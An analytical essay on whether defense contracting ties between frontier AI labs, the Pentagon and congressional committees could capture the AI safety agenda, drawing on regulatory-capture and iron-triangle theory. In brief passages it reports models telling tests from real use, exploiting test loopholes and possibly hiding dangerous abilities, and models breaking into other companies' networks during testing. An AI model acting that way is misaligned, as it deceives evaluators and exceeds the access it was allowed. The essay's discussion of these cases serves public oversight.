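# Will Defense Procurement Networks Capture the Frontier AI Safety Agenda?

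## The labs, the Pentagon, the committees and what capture means

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon (the Trump administration also calls it the Department of War), awarded contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, DeepMind's parent company.

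The same companies are at the center of a public argument about what could go wrong with AI. Governments, companies and universities can't work on every danger at once, so they have to choose. The safety agenda is the set of AI dangers that get money, researchers and rules as a result, and their order of priority. The worry is that the labs, the Pentagon and the congressional committees that oversee it will come to make these choices among themselves, to suit their own needs. Political scientists call that kind of outcome capture, and they have argued for decades about how to tell it from ordinary influence.

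The labs are in an unusual position because they supply the military, would be subject to safety rules, and hold much of the expertise needed to write those rules. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced the July awards, it described the companies as leaders both in building advanced models and in dealing with the risks those models pose (CDAO, 2025).

### Six kinds of danger

The agenda covers six kinds of danger. A military buyer has a clear stake in some and little in others. The last column gives the stake one would expect the Pentagon to have based on its job alone, without considering what it has done.

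| Problem | What can go wrong | Likely interest of a military buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for attack | Someone uses a model to break into computer systems or to make biological or chemical weapons | Strong: enemies could do this, and the military may want the cyber abilities for itself |
| Theft of models | A rival state or criminal group copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | Strong: an adversary would gain the same tool |
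| Misalignment and loss of control | A model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, in the worst case beyond anyone's power to stop it | Mixed: commanders want systems that obey, but the research could delay their use |
| Unreliability in use | A model invents facts, writes faulty code or gives bad advice | Strong for military tasks, weaker for civilian ones |
| Surveillance and concentration of power | A government or company uses AI to watch people or to gain control over them | Conflicted: the Pentagon is itself a possible user |
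| Everyday harms to users | Fraud, sexual images of people who never consented, unhealthy attachment to chatbots | Slight |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts many of the same risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning harms that follow from wide use across society. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, while malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control. Neither model theft nor the concentration of power has its own section, so an agenda can have gaps that no defense contractor caused. Bengio and colleagues count job losses as a systemic risk, but these belong more to economic policy than to safety.

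The six kinds also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves differently during tests could hide an ability to help with weapons. A government that paid for weapons tests but neglected misalignment might therefore be unable to trust the results.

### How defense money and rules move

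Each year's defense budget starts with the president's request, which normally reaches Congress in early February. The Pentagon also sends proposals for changes in law. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then question the department's civilian and military leaders in hearings, and each committee writes a version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process. The act sets defense policy and authorizes spending on particular programs. Subcommittees write the first drafts. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* include seven for the fiscal 2027 bill, one of them from the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The full committees amend the drafts, each chamber amends and passes its own bill, and a conference of members, mainly from the same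 two committees, settles the differences. Each chamber must then accept or reject the conference text without amending it.

Congress has enacted the bill for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the act notes that members use it to carry legislation that belongs to other committees because it passes so regularly. When an amendment falls within another House committee's jurisdiction, the House Armed Services Committee typically wants a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to consider it. The Senate Armed Services Committee amends the bill mostly in closed session. Both committees also publish reports that instruct officials to do certain things by certain dates. These instructions have no legal force, and the full chambers do not debate or amend them, but agency officials generally treat them as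 mandates. A defense committee can therefore steer the Pentagon's work on AI through report language that most members of Congress never vote on.

Authorization doesn't provide money, which requires a separate bill from the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* put the president's request at $1,072.7 billion and the committee's recommendation at almost exactly the same amount. Appropriations can stall. According to the committee, fiscal 2025 was the first time the military spent a whole year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely extends earlier funding. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported in August that three of the four committees had marked up the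 request. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions of the NDAA in mid-October. By then, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the other.

Once Congress has provided the money, Pentagon offices sign contracts. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard rulebook for purchases, but under an other transaction agreement, officials and the company negotiate their own terms from scratch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on other transactions lists solicitation, publication, competition and pricing among the areas where the usual requirements don't apply, though ethics and national security rules still do. Congress has not expressly created a way for losing bidders to protest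 these awards, so the authority to hear their complaints is more limited than for ordinary contracts and is spread over more courts. The Pentagon can use these agreements for research, prototypes, and production of successful prototypes. A new military use of a commercial technology counts as a prototype, so the agreements suit AI models that companies have already built for other customers.

Spending through agreements for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress. One way to qualify for a prototype agreement is to include a nontraditional defense contractor, roughly a company that does not usually sell to the government. The category is broad enough to include Microsoft, which had $1.7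 billion in obligations over four years. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, officials can give the same company the production work without a new competition. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made these agreements the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition track.

This approach gives the Pentagon access to companies that would otherwise stay away, but GAO has warned more than once that it risks reducing accountability and transparency. The Pentagon also cannot systematically trace how many prototypes lead to ordinary production contracts. For AI safety, this means that a clause on what a model may be used for can be negotiated privately, with little public record.

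Two offices matter most for frontier models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which made the July 2025 awards under its own buying authority, exists to speed up the military's adoption of data, analytics and AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes how Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the office under the undersecretary for research and engineering in August 2025. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of CDAO saw the move as a strong signal that AI is now a clear priority. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy gave the office seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, which CDAO offers to all the department's military, civilian and contract employees.

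The other office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and tests frontier models. It belongs to the Commerce Department, so the main buyer and the main tester answer to different cabinet secretaries, at least formally.

### What counts as capture

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only that one interested observer expected capture. They think people diagnose capture far too easily, usually from a motive, a suspicious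 job move or an outcome that favored the industry. An industry can also gain by accident, through officials' mistakes, or because a policy that serves the public also benefits the industry.

Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when an industry, deliberately and repeatedly, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Three things have to be shown:

- a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could prove it wrong
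- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the interest of a particular group
- action by that group, taken with intent and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Few cases meet this standard. The closest American example they can find is the now-abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could enter a market, and even there they say the third part is hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, called the definition exceptionally demanding, mostly because the public interest is so hard to identify. Engstrom (2013) similarly argues that any claim of capture depends on a judgment about what policy would have been without the group's influence.

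Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a policy still does the public more good than no policy, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or entirely replaced the policy. A testing program that focused too much on military threats but still caught dangerous models would be weakly captured. They add a type called corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. That is the more likely danger in AI, where Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary.

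The standard has to be extended in two ways to cover AI safety. Carpenter and Moss wrote about regulation, but the safety agenda also includes funding and research. They also wrote mostly about industry, though they accept that other interests, such as labor unions, can capture a policy. Capture is harder to establish for the Pentagon than for a union, because the Pentagon answers to an elected president and is funded by Congress. When it gets the policy it wants, that is sometimes democratic government working normally. To establish capture, one would have to show that the Pentagon pushed policy in a direction that neither Congress nor the public had chosen.

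On one workable account of the public interest, the attention each danger gets should depend on how likely it is, how severe it would be for the public as a whole, and how much it could be reduced by more work. Bengio and colleagues provide a rough outside measure of this, but they do not rank the risks against each other, their evidence stops in December 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers. On another credible account, which Carpenter and Moss also mention, the public interest is what elected majorities repeatedly choose. A defense committee that puts cyberattack first and keeps winning floor votes is then expressing the public interest, whatever the experts think. A charge of capture is much stronger if it holds on both accounts.

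### Keeping questions off the agenda

All of this assumes a visible change in policy. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that scholars who look for power only in decisions miss half of it. People also exercise power by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures so that only "safe" issues, which threaten nobody who already holds power, come up for decision. Suppose Congress spent a year debating how to test whether models can help with bioweapons and never took up whether the military may use the same models to analyze data on Americans. Every vote might be fair, and the outcome would still favor the Pentagon. Agenda capture is this kind of control over which problems get considered at all.

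*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz conflated covert control by particular people with a general bias in a political system that nobody in particular directs. Only covert control meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. They likewise count what they call cultural capture, where regulators absorb an industry's way of thinking, only if the companies set out to bring it about and the public was worse off as a result. So a proposal that someone quietly blocked is evidence of agenda capture, but a topic that nobody raised is not, even if it deserved a hearing.

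### Evidence on funding, research and rules

If funding were captured, it would shift toward dangers that matter to a military buyer, such as cyberattack and model theft, and away from misalignment, concentration of power or everyday harms, by more than new evidence can explain. Some shift would be reasonable even without capture. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence to be robust for software vulnerabilities and much thinner for risks that depend on future abilities. Showing capture would also require evidence linking the change to a lab or the Pentagon, such as a legislative proposal or a lobbying request that a committee then followed. Growth in civilian and charitable funding for the other dangers would be evidence against capture. So would a similar shift among governments and donors with no tie to the Pentagon, since that would suggest a common cause.

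Influence over what researchers study has to be judged separately from funding, because funding does not determine who gets access to models or what they may publish. Strong evidence of capture would be a lab closing a team or withholding results because a defense customer objected, or CAISI changing its tests after a request from a lab or the Pentagon. Secrecy alone proves little, because companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. A shift of researchers toward cyber work also proves little if models have just become better at hacking. The case for capture weakens if outside researchers can still examine the models, publish findings that the labs and the military dislike, and get officials to act on them.

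Rules leave the best paper trail. An investigator would look for military exemptions, softened duties and abandoned provisions, and then for a lab or Pentagon official who had asked for them. The statement accompanying the final NDAA has a section on provisions that one chamber backed and the conference left out, and the waiver letters record where other committees stood aside. Both help trace nondecisions. The closed Senate sessions leave much less evidence. A rule that Congress passed over the objections of the labs or the Pentagon counts against capture, especially if it costs them money or restricts what they can do. A proposal that lost an open vote after a wide debate is weak evidence either way.

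### Four views

The closed-alliance view is that the labs, the Pentagon and the Armed Services Committees are forming a subgovernment, or iron triangle. This is a small, stable alliance of an agency, its suppliers and its congressional committees that settles policy in one field. People who think the field is too open for that see an issue network, a large and shifting set of people and groups who use shared expertise to contest policy, with no one in control. Defenders of defense ties hold that a demanding military customer brings money, security and testing that make AI safer for everybody. The coercion view is that the Pentagon is using its power as a buyer and as an arm of the state to make the labs give up their own safety limits.

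The four views differ over which parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard are met. Those who see a closed alliance have to establish all three parts. The issue-network camp doubts that any one group's actions could produce the shift in policy, while defenders of defense ties deny that the shift runs against the public interest. Those who see coercion accept that it does, but attribute the intent to the Pentagon rather than the labs. If they are right, a lab's signature on a defense contract is poor evidence of what the lab wanted.

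## The view that a closed defense alliance is forming

The theory behind this view goes back at least to Griffith's *The impasse of democracy* (1939), which described "whirlpools" in Washington, where legislators, administrators, lobbyists and scholars gathered around a problem they all cared about (quoted in Hayes, 2009, *Iron Triangles*). Griffith thought these people were closer to one another than members of Congress generally were, so anyone who wanted to know how policy came about should study the whirlpools as well as the formal institutions. The political scientist J. Leiper Freeman followed part of this advice in a 1955 book, revised as *The political process* (1965), on relations between executive bureaus and congressional committees, two corners of what was later called the iron triangle.

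In 1964 the journalist Douglass Cater called such alliances subgovernments. His main example was sugar policy, according to a May 1964 review in The New York Review of Books. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, the head of the Agriculture Department's sugar division and industry representatives normally settled it among themselves. Cater blamed the fragmentation of American government, arguing that subgovernments filled the gap where neither the president nor a majority in Congress could impose its will. As Hayes summarizes the theory, members keep off the agenda anything that might upset past bargains, and they discourage intruders such as investigative journalists and consumer advocates. This resembles the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz had described in 1962.

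Cater thought the defense subgovernment was looser than the one for sugar. He called it "loosely knit" and so large that others could occasionally discipline it, though he still considered it perhaps the most troubling concentration of power in American life. People who apply the theory to AI often have the tighter sugar model in mind.

Adams (1981) set out to document the defense triangle company by company in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*. Gordon Adams was then director of military research at the Council on Economic Priorities in New York, according to the Wilson Center. He studied the eight most powerful contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop, Rockwell International and United Technologies. He found that their contracts, corporate structure, research, Washington offices, campaign contributions, hiring of government personnel and seats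 on federal advisory committees all gave them ways to influence the government.

Research and development was central to the triangle. Over 60 percent of federal research money went to aerospace and defense programs, and specialists in the agencies and the companies were defining new weapons long before most members of Congress heard of them. Companies gained access to this money partly through people who changed jobs and partly through trade associations and advisory committees. Some of this closeness was inevitable, and it did not always harm the public. Adams recommended changes in disclosure rules to curb the companies' political power.

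Who Rules America?, a website on power in the United States, describes the minutes of an industry council that advised the Pentagon from 1962 to 1972. More than half of the agenda items concerned the smooth flow of money from government to industry. In May 1964, for example, the members discussed which costs a contractor could charge to the government and who would own technical data. The minutes show that the companies had regular access to the people who wrote the buying rules, but access alone doesn't prove that the companies changed those rules.

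### How the circle closes

The alliance does not need a conspiracy, because each participant has something the others want.

| Participant | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon offices | Contracts, research money, early notice of what the military will need | Technology, and allies when Congress examines the budget |
| Companies | Products, technical advice, jobs in members' districts, campaign money | Revenue, and a say in requirements before anyone else sees them |
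| Armed Services Committees | Legal authority, budget support, protection from other committees | Local jobs, donations, expert information, credit for a strong defense |

Suppose a Pentagon office wants a new system. It asks the likely suppliers what is possible, and their answers shape the requirement. A congressional committee hears from the office and the suppliers, who now agree, and authorizes the program. Employees then depend on it, and members of Congress have a reason to keep it going. By the time the public learns of it, opponents have to argue for cancelling an existing program. How far committee members steer contracts toward their own districts is disputed, but this arrangement can work even if they do little of it.

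Outsiders drop out because taking part is expensive and never ends. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014), a chapter in the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, gives an example from banking. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organizations joined the public debate over financial reform in 2009 and 2010. The work then moved to the agencies writing the detailed rules. The head of one agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for over 90 percent of its 475 meetings in five months. Similarly, a civil liberties group might win a public fight over one clause of the NDAA but have nobody available for the many later meetings about how the Pentagon carries it out.

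Expertise and secrecy make scrutiny harder still. Seymour Melman, a critic of the war economy, argued in 1970 that the mystery around military technology made it seem that only people with advanced knowledge or secret information were fit to discuss it. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that corporate secrecy shields the developers of frontier models, while classification shields what the military does with the models. A member of an Armed Services Committee could get past much of this by asking questions in a closed session, so the closed-alliance view depends on members having little wish to ask.

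### Agreement without bribery

Kwak, a law professor, describes three ways cultural capture can happen without a bribe or the hope of a job. Officials are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, from people of higher status, and from people in their social networks.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments far removed from government. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoons more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another study, researchers labeled some people "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz. The labels were effectively random, but other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These results make it plausible that status and group loyalty affect officials too, but they don't show how much.

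Kwak's account of bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis is closer to the AI case. Regulators who might not understand the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were wrong and a new theory with little practical testing. Famous economists supported the new theory, and accepting it brought prestige. A Pentagon official judging whether a lab's safety tests are good enough is in a similar position. The old testing methods fit large language models badly, the new ones are unproven, and the best-known experts on the new ones often work for the supplier. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter more when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it.

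In military AI, the shared belief would be that the United States must adopt the technology before China does. A lab executive, a CDAO official and a committee staffer could all hold it sincerely, and then agree that a slow test is itself dangerous. They might also be right, which is why cultural capture is so hard to prove. Kwak admits that in most cases it will be impossible to show that it decided an outcome. He conceded the point again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), after readers asked how anyone could demonstrate it. Regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes, he wrote, and nobody collects data on social ties such as whose children go to school together.

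Group loyalty can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often take the job because they want to protect the environment. If the people testing models at CAISI think of themselves mainly as safety researchers, that loyalty could make them harder to capture. Staff members' backgrounds matter as well as the number who later leave for a lab.

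### Khlaaf and West on risk thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, have made the most detailed argument that defense ties are weakening safety. They focus on the standard a system has to meet before someone relies on it, and on who sets that standard. They do not use the triangle model and say little about congressional committees.

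Khlaaf and West start from the premise that deciding how much risk to accept is a public choice. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the first formal methods for setting one. He held that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to society. Khlaaf and West argue that the United States largely followed this principle for nuclear power, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. But by their own account, Starr went beyond measuring risk and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Public institutions could then debate that number.

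The next premise is that the labs and some AI safety organizations have set such thresholds for AI themselves because nobody else has. According to Khlaaf and West, these groups use a supposed arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify fast adoption. The first claim is hard to dispute, since the labs did write their own safety frameworks. The second claim combines groups with opposing aims. Many people who fear catastrophe from AI want to slow its development, and some oppose military use altogether.

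Khlaaf and West then argue that the labs have changed what safety words mean, which they call "safety revisionism". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It has to meet a threshold that someone else has already set. On one common scale, the safety integrity level, the highest level allows a protective system to fail between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the times it is needed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, used a safety case in its safety framework to help set the threshold. Labs also promised in their frameworks that models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means a realistic attack on an organization's defenses, came to mean prompting a model until it produced something harmful.

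This is the strongest part of their argument, because readers can check it against the frameworks. An official who sees the term "safety case" could easily assume that a model has met the standard for an aircraft or a reactor. But Khlaaf and West go too far when they treat tests of dangerous abilities as having little to do with safety. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon gives the public some information about a danger the model creates. It doesn't measure whether the model will correctly translate an intercepted message for a commander, so a government needs both kinds of test.

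Khlaaf and West's evidence that the Pentagon adopted the weaker approach comes mainly from Task Force Lima, which it set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defense. They say the task force looked at general capabilities and did not build on traditional military testing, which checks a system against the requirements of a specific mission. The task force ended with the creation of an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, meant for quick experiments with users. But the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The case supports the claim that the Pentagon put speed first, but it does not establish that the labs asked it to.

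The last premise is that lower military standards will spread to civilian areas such as policing, energy and border control. Khlaaf and West note that military and civilian standards influence each other, citing a 2018 presentation on NATO's use of civil standards, which is an example of the military borrowing from civilians. They do not document a civilian regulator that accepted a weaker test for AI because the Pentagon had, so this premise is a prediction for now.

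Even if all the premises are right, they would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Khlaaf and West leave open whether anyone weakened the safety principles on purpose. Their argument better fits Kwak's looser idea of cultural capture, in which officials accept the industry's vocabulary and, with it, the industry's standards.

### When suppliers forecast their own risks

Khlaaf made a more specific criticism of later contracts. The Intercept, in an article that the AI Now Institute excerpts, reported that the Pentagon had arranged for the labs to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help officials anticipate dangers from upcoming models, including the labs' own. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessment would serve the public better. She pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other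 companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies were fit to help build the guardrails.

A central objection in the closed-alliance view is that a company forecasting risks can influence which ones its customer prepares for, and has little reason to dwell on a risk that would make the customer stop buying. If the forecasts stay inside the Pentagon, nobody outside can check what the company left out. Agenda capture could therefore happen without anyone blocking a proposal.

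However, the labs know things about unreleased models that no outsider does, so the Pentagon would be less prepared if it refused to ask them. The conflict of interest becomes serious if officials rely on the labs' forecasts alone, or if the labs can stop independent testers from checking those forecasts. The contract wording doesn't make clear whether either is the case.

In 2025, Khlaaf and West treated many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. A model breaking into another company's network is a concrete example of such a capability. The break-ins strengthen Khlaaf's case against relying on the labs' word, but they also weaken the case for dismissing the tests that look for this behavior.

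### What the view predicts

If a closed alliance is forming, its effects should differ across the six kinds of danger.

| Danger | What a closed alliance would do | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for attack | Fund and test it first, keep many results secret, and study enemies' use more than the military's own | Test results that delay a model the Pentagon wants |
| Theft of models | Pay for better security, through rules that established suppliers can meet more easily than newcomers | Costly security rules that the labs opposed |
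| Misalignment and loss of control | Support work that makes models obey their operators, and neglect work that could delay their use | Steady funding for research that slows military adoption |
| Unreliability in use | Accept suppliers' own tests and general benchmarks | Independent tests for each task, with failure limits and the power to reject a model |
| Surveillance and concentration of power | Leave the limits to private contract terms and keep them out of the NDAA | A law restricting the Pentagon's own use |
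| Everyday harms to users | Ignore them | Little, since other committees can act without disturbing the alliance |

Surveillance is the most useful test of this view, because the Pentagon might use it itself and an amendment restricting it would have to get past the Armed Services Committees. Attention to cyberattacks is weak evidence either way, because almost any government would want to prevent them.

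Khlaaf and West think talk of hypothetical machine intentions draws attention away from ordinary testing and makes AI products seem powerful. They would expect such talk to thrive alongside defense contracts, so more money for misalignment research would fit their view but count against the usual closed-alliance view. Anyone who cites both views could claim either more or less funding as support unless they say in advance which result would prove them wrong.

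### Do the labs resemble defense contractors?

The weakest premise is that the labs are like the companies Adams studied. *Profits of War*, by Hartung and Semler, shows how large and concentrated the traditional arms business still is. Private firms received $2.4 trillion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024, about 54 percent of the department's discretionary spending. Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman received $771 billion of that, including $313 billion for Lockheed Martin alone. These figures support the older concern about a military-industrial complex, but they also show how far the labs are from its center.

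Traditional defense contractors need the Pentagon because few other customers can buy a fighter jet or a submarine. Senator William Proxmire, who led hearings on military waste, argued in 1970 that such firms couldn't convert to consumer goods and so kept relying on military contracts. The AI labs sell much the same models to businesses and the public as to the Pentagon, and earn most of their income from those civilian customers, so they can turn the Pentagon down and survive. Their civilian customers, employees and outside researchers also see enough of the models to object, which nobody outside the military could do with a secret aircraft.

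Unlike the labs, a contractor can also build parts in many congressional districts and ask their members to defend the program. The labs mostly produce software and have far fewer local jobs to offer. They have been large military suppliers for only a short time, whereas subgovernments draw much of their strength from years of routine dealings. If the Pentagon has to coerce the labs, as the fourth view holds, the alliance is hardly stable yet.

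People who hold the closed-alliance view have a good answer to the objection that AI labs employ too few people. Employment at military contractors fell from an estimated 3.2 million in the mid-1980s to 1.1 million in 2020, according to the Transition Security Project's *Labor of the US Military Industrial Complex* (2026). Pentagon budgets rose by 22 percent over the same period. The industry evidently did not need a huge workforce to keep its funding, so the labs may not need one either.

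Proponents of this view can answer the objection about revenue by arguing that the government depends on the labs. Only a few American companies build frontier models, and as more military work relies on those models, it becomes harder for officials to punish a supplier or accept a safety rule that would interrupt the service. The labs may also want things from Washington that matter more to them than a contract payment, such as access to classified work, protection from foreign rivals and influence over future regulation. A lab could then have strong reasons to please the Pentagon while earning little from it.

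This reply is plausible, but it changes the theory. Adams could count contracts, donations and job moves. If the reward is now goodwill or a shared outlook, almost any friendly contact could count as evidence. Supporters of the view can also point out that Cater's defense subgovernment was loosely knit. But the more loosely they define the alliance, the more it resembles an issue network, the alternative Hugh Heclo later proposed. To distinguish the two, they need to find decisions that the labs, the Pentagon and the committees made among themselves while informed outsiders tried and failed to take part.

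## The view that the field is too open to capture

The political scientist Hugh Heclo proposed the issue network in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978), when most people who studied Washington took iron triangles for granted. He called the triangle theory "disastrously incomplete" rather than wrong. Scholars had based it largely on early studies of farming, water and public works, where a few people with money at stake could settle policy among themselves. The federal government had since taken on much more, and Heclo found it almost impossible to say who controlled national policy on abortion, energy or consumer protection. He argued that people who looked for a few powerful insiders were missing the much larger number of people who influenced what those insiders did.

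If AI safety is a field of this kind, the labs and the Pentagon can push for what they want, but so can many other people who know the subject, and no alliance can shut them out for long.

### How an issue network works

Every member of a subgovernment has a direct economic interest in the program, like a sugar grower who profits from a quota. Issue networks include companies too, but many members care more about the issue than about any money they could make from it, and they may come to treat it as a personal interest. People move in and out of these networks so often that Heclo thought it nearly impossible to say where one ended.

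Members earn their place more by knowing the arguments about a particular policy than by formal training. They follow the policy, discuss it and try to influence it. Heclo's examples ranged from people who turn up at local planning hearings to a professor whom the White House quietly phones for an opinion. Members share a body of knowledge but do not necessarily agree on anything. A network is therefore looser than a coalition, whose members act together, or an interest group, whose members share beliefs.

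President Carter's energy plan showed how hard such an open field was to control. Experts close to the conservation movement drafted it, largely bypassed people concerned with the wider economy, and had to amend it at the last minute. Once it reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear power specialists and civil rights groups that wanted jobs all raised their own concerns, and nobody could turn them into a coalition.

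Heclo thought networks gave experts in Congress and the agencies a common language, and gave officials more room to maneuver because they could look for support in many places. But he also thought networks made decisions harder to reach. Members gain standing by finding complications in what looked simple and by challenging accepted wisdom, so there is always another study to consider. They want the right policy more than they want agreement, and they dislike the trades between issues that politicians make.

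Heclo also thought networks made decisions harder to defend to the public. Voters had not chosen the experts, and the political appointees who dealt with the experts rarely had to listen to an ordinary citizen. Hearing more arguments from experts could leave people believing nobody. Between 1964 and 1976, the share of Americans who thought quite a few of the people running the government didn't know what they were doing rose from 28 to 52 percent, though he accepted that this had many causes.

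Although a field that can't reach a decision is hard to capture, these weaknesses matter for AI safety because the Pentagon can sign a contract and agree on terms of use while the experts are still arguing about what the terms should be.

Heclo thought it would be foolish to suggest that networks were about to replace triangles. Networks lay on top of the older alliances and sometimes broke into them, as environmentalists had with the Army Corps of Engineers, once the textbook example of a subgovernment. He also doubted that the country would go back to a pattern in which Washington did little and the states experimented, but it has done so on AI safety.

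### The missing broker

Heclo offered examples rather than measurements. The American Bar Foundation's *The Hollow Core* (1993), by John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury, drew on interviews with more than 300 interest groups, about 800 lobbyists and 300 government officials across agriculture, energy, health and labor policy.

*Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared* (Heinz, 2011) describes how researchers looked for a center among Washington lobbyists. In 1983 and 1984 they showed 776 lobbyists and other Washington representatives a list of 72 well-known ones, 18 from each of four fields, and asked which of them would take the trouble to help briefly without a fee. They then drew a map that placed two of the 72 close together if many of the same respondents knew them both. Anyone who linked the four fields would have appeared near the middle, but the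 middle was empty. Even Clark Clifford, a former defense secretary and one of the most famous lawyers in Washington, appeared off to one side among particular clients.

Perhaps nobody could cover four such different subjects, so the team also mapped each field separately. It again found no broker. In energy, the well-known representatives formed three blocks: producers and pipelines, oil distributors and public utilities, and nuclear and public power. Between 65 and 79 percent of possible ties existed within each block, compared with at most 29 percent between blocks. In labor policy, management representatives reported 15 percent of the possible ties to their union counterparts, who reported 5 percent in return.

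This is good evidence against a single elite that runs everything, but it is weaker evidence about defense, which the team did not study. Their maps also left out government officials. Heinz concedes that officials might have been the brokers, since most of the "central circle" that the sociologist Gwen Moore found among national leaders in the early 1970s held government posts. A later study of criminal justice in Cook County, Illinois, did include officials and still found an empty center. But when Heinz and other colleagues studied conservative and libertarian lawyers, they found six people in the middle, including former attorney general Edwin Meese. Heinz took this to support the idea that narrow, like-minded coalitions form around a center. A group of lab executives, Pentagon officials and committee staff would be such a coalition if they all believed that America must adopt AI before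 China does.

An older objection draws on the political scientist Grant McConnell, whom Domhoff quotes in *Who Rules America?* McConnell argued in 1966 that narrow elites controlled substantial parts of the government while mostly staying out of larger questions. If he was right, one area of American politics can be captured even without a broker at the center.

### Taking a dispute somewhere else

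Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained how a captured policy area can open up. In their account, a policy monopoly lasts because a small group controls the institution that makes the decisions and because most people accept a view of the issue that gives them no reason to interfere, usually that it is technical and best left to specialists. The losing side challenges that view by describing the issue as a matter of health, rights or cost. It also takes the issue to another venue, such as a court, a state legislature or a different congressional committee, where the decision-makers may be more sympathetic. Each new venue brings attention, which draws in more people, who try more venues.

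Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, call the result "subsystem collapse", meaning that interests unfriendly to an industry gain meaningful access to the policy process. They treat collapse as a matter of degree. They studied civilian nuclear power, which also grew out of a military program. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission, a joint committee of Congress and the industry largely ran nuclear policy among themselves, helped by the promise of cheap, clean electricity. Critics made nuclear power a safety and environmental issue and fought it in licensing hearings, in the courts and at the state level. By 1977, Congress had abolished both the commission and the joint committee.

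Opponents can use the same tactic in AI. If the Armed Services Committees treat the use of a model as a procurement question, an opponent can call it a privacy question and go to the Judiciary Committees. Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to court.

### States without a defense budget

Heclo, Heinz's team, and Baumgartner and Jones did not write about frontier AI, so applying their theories to it is an inference. The inference is strongest for the states, which buy no weapons and have no Armed Services Committees. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

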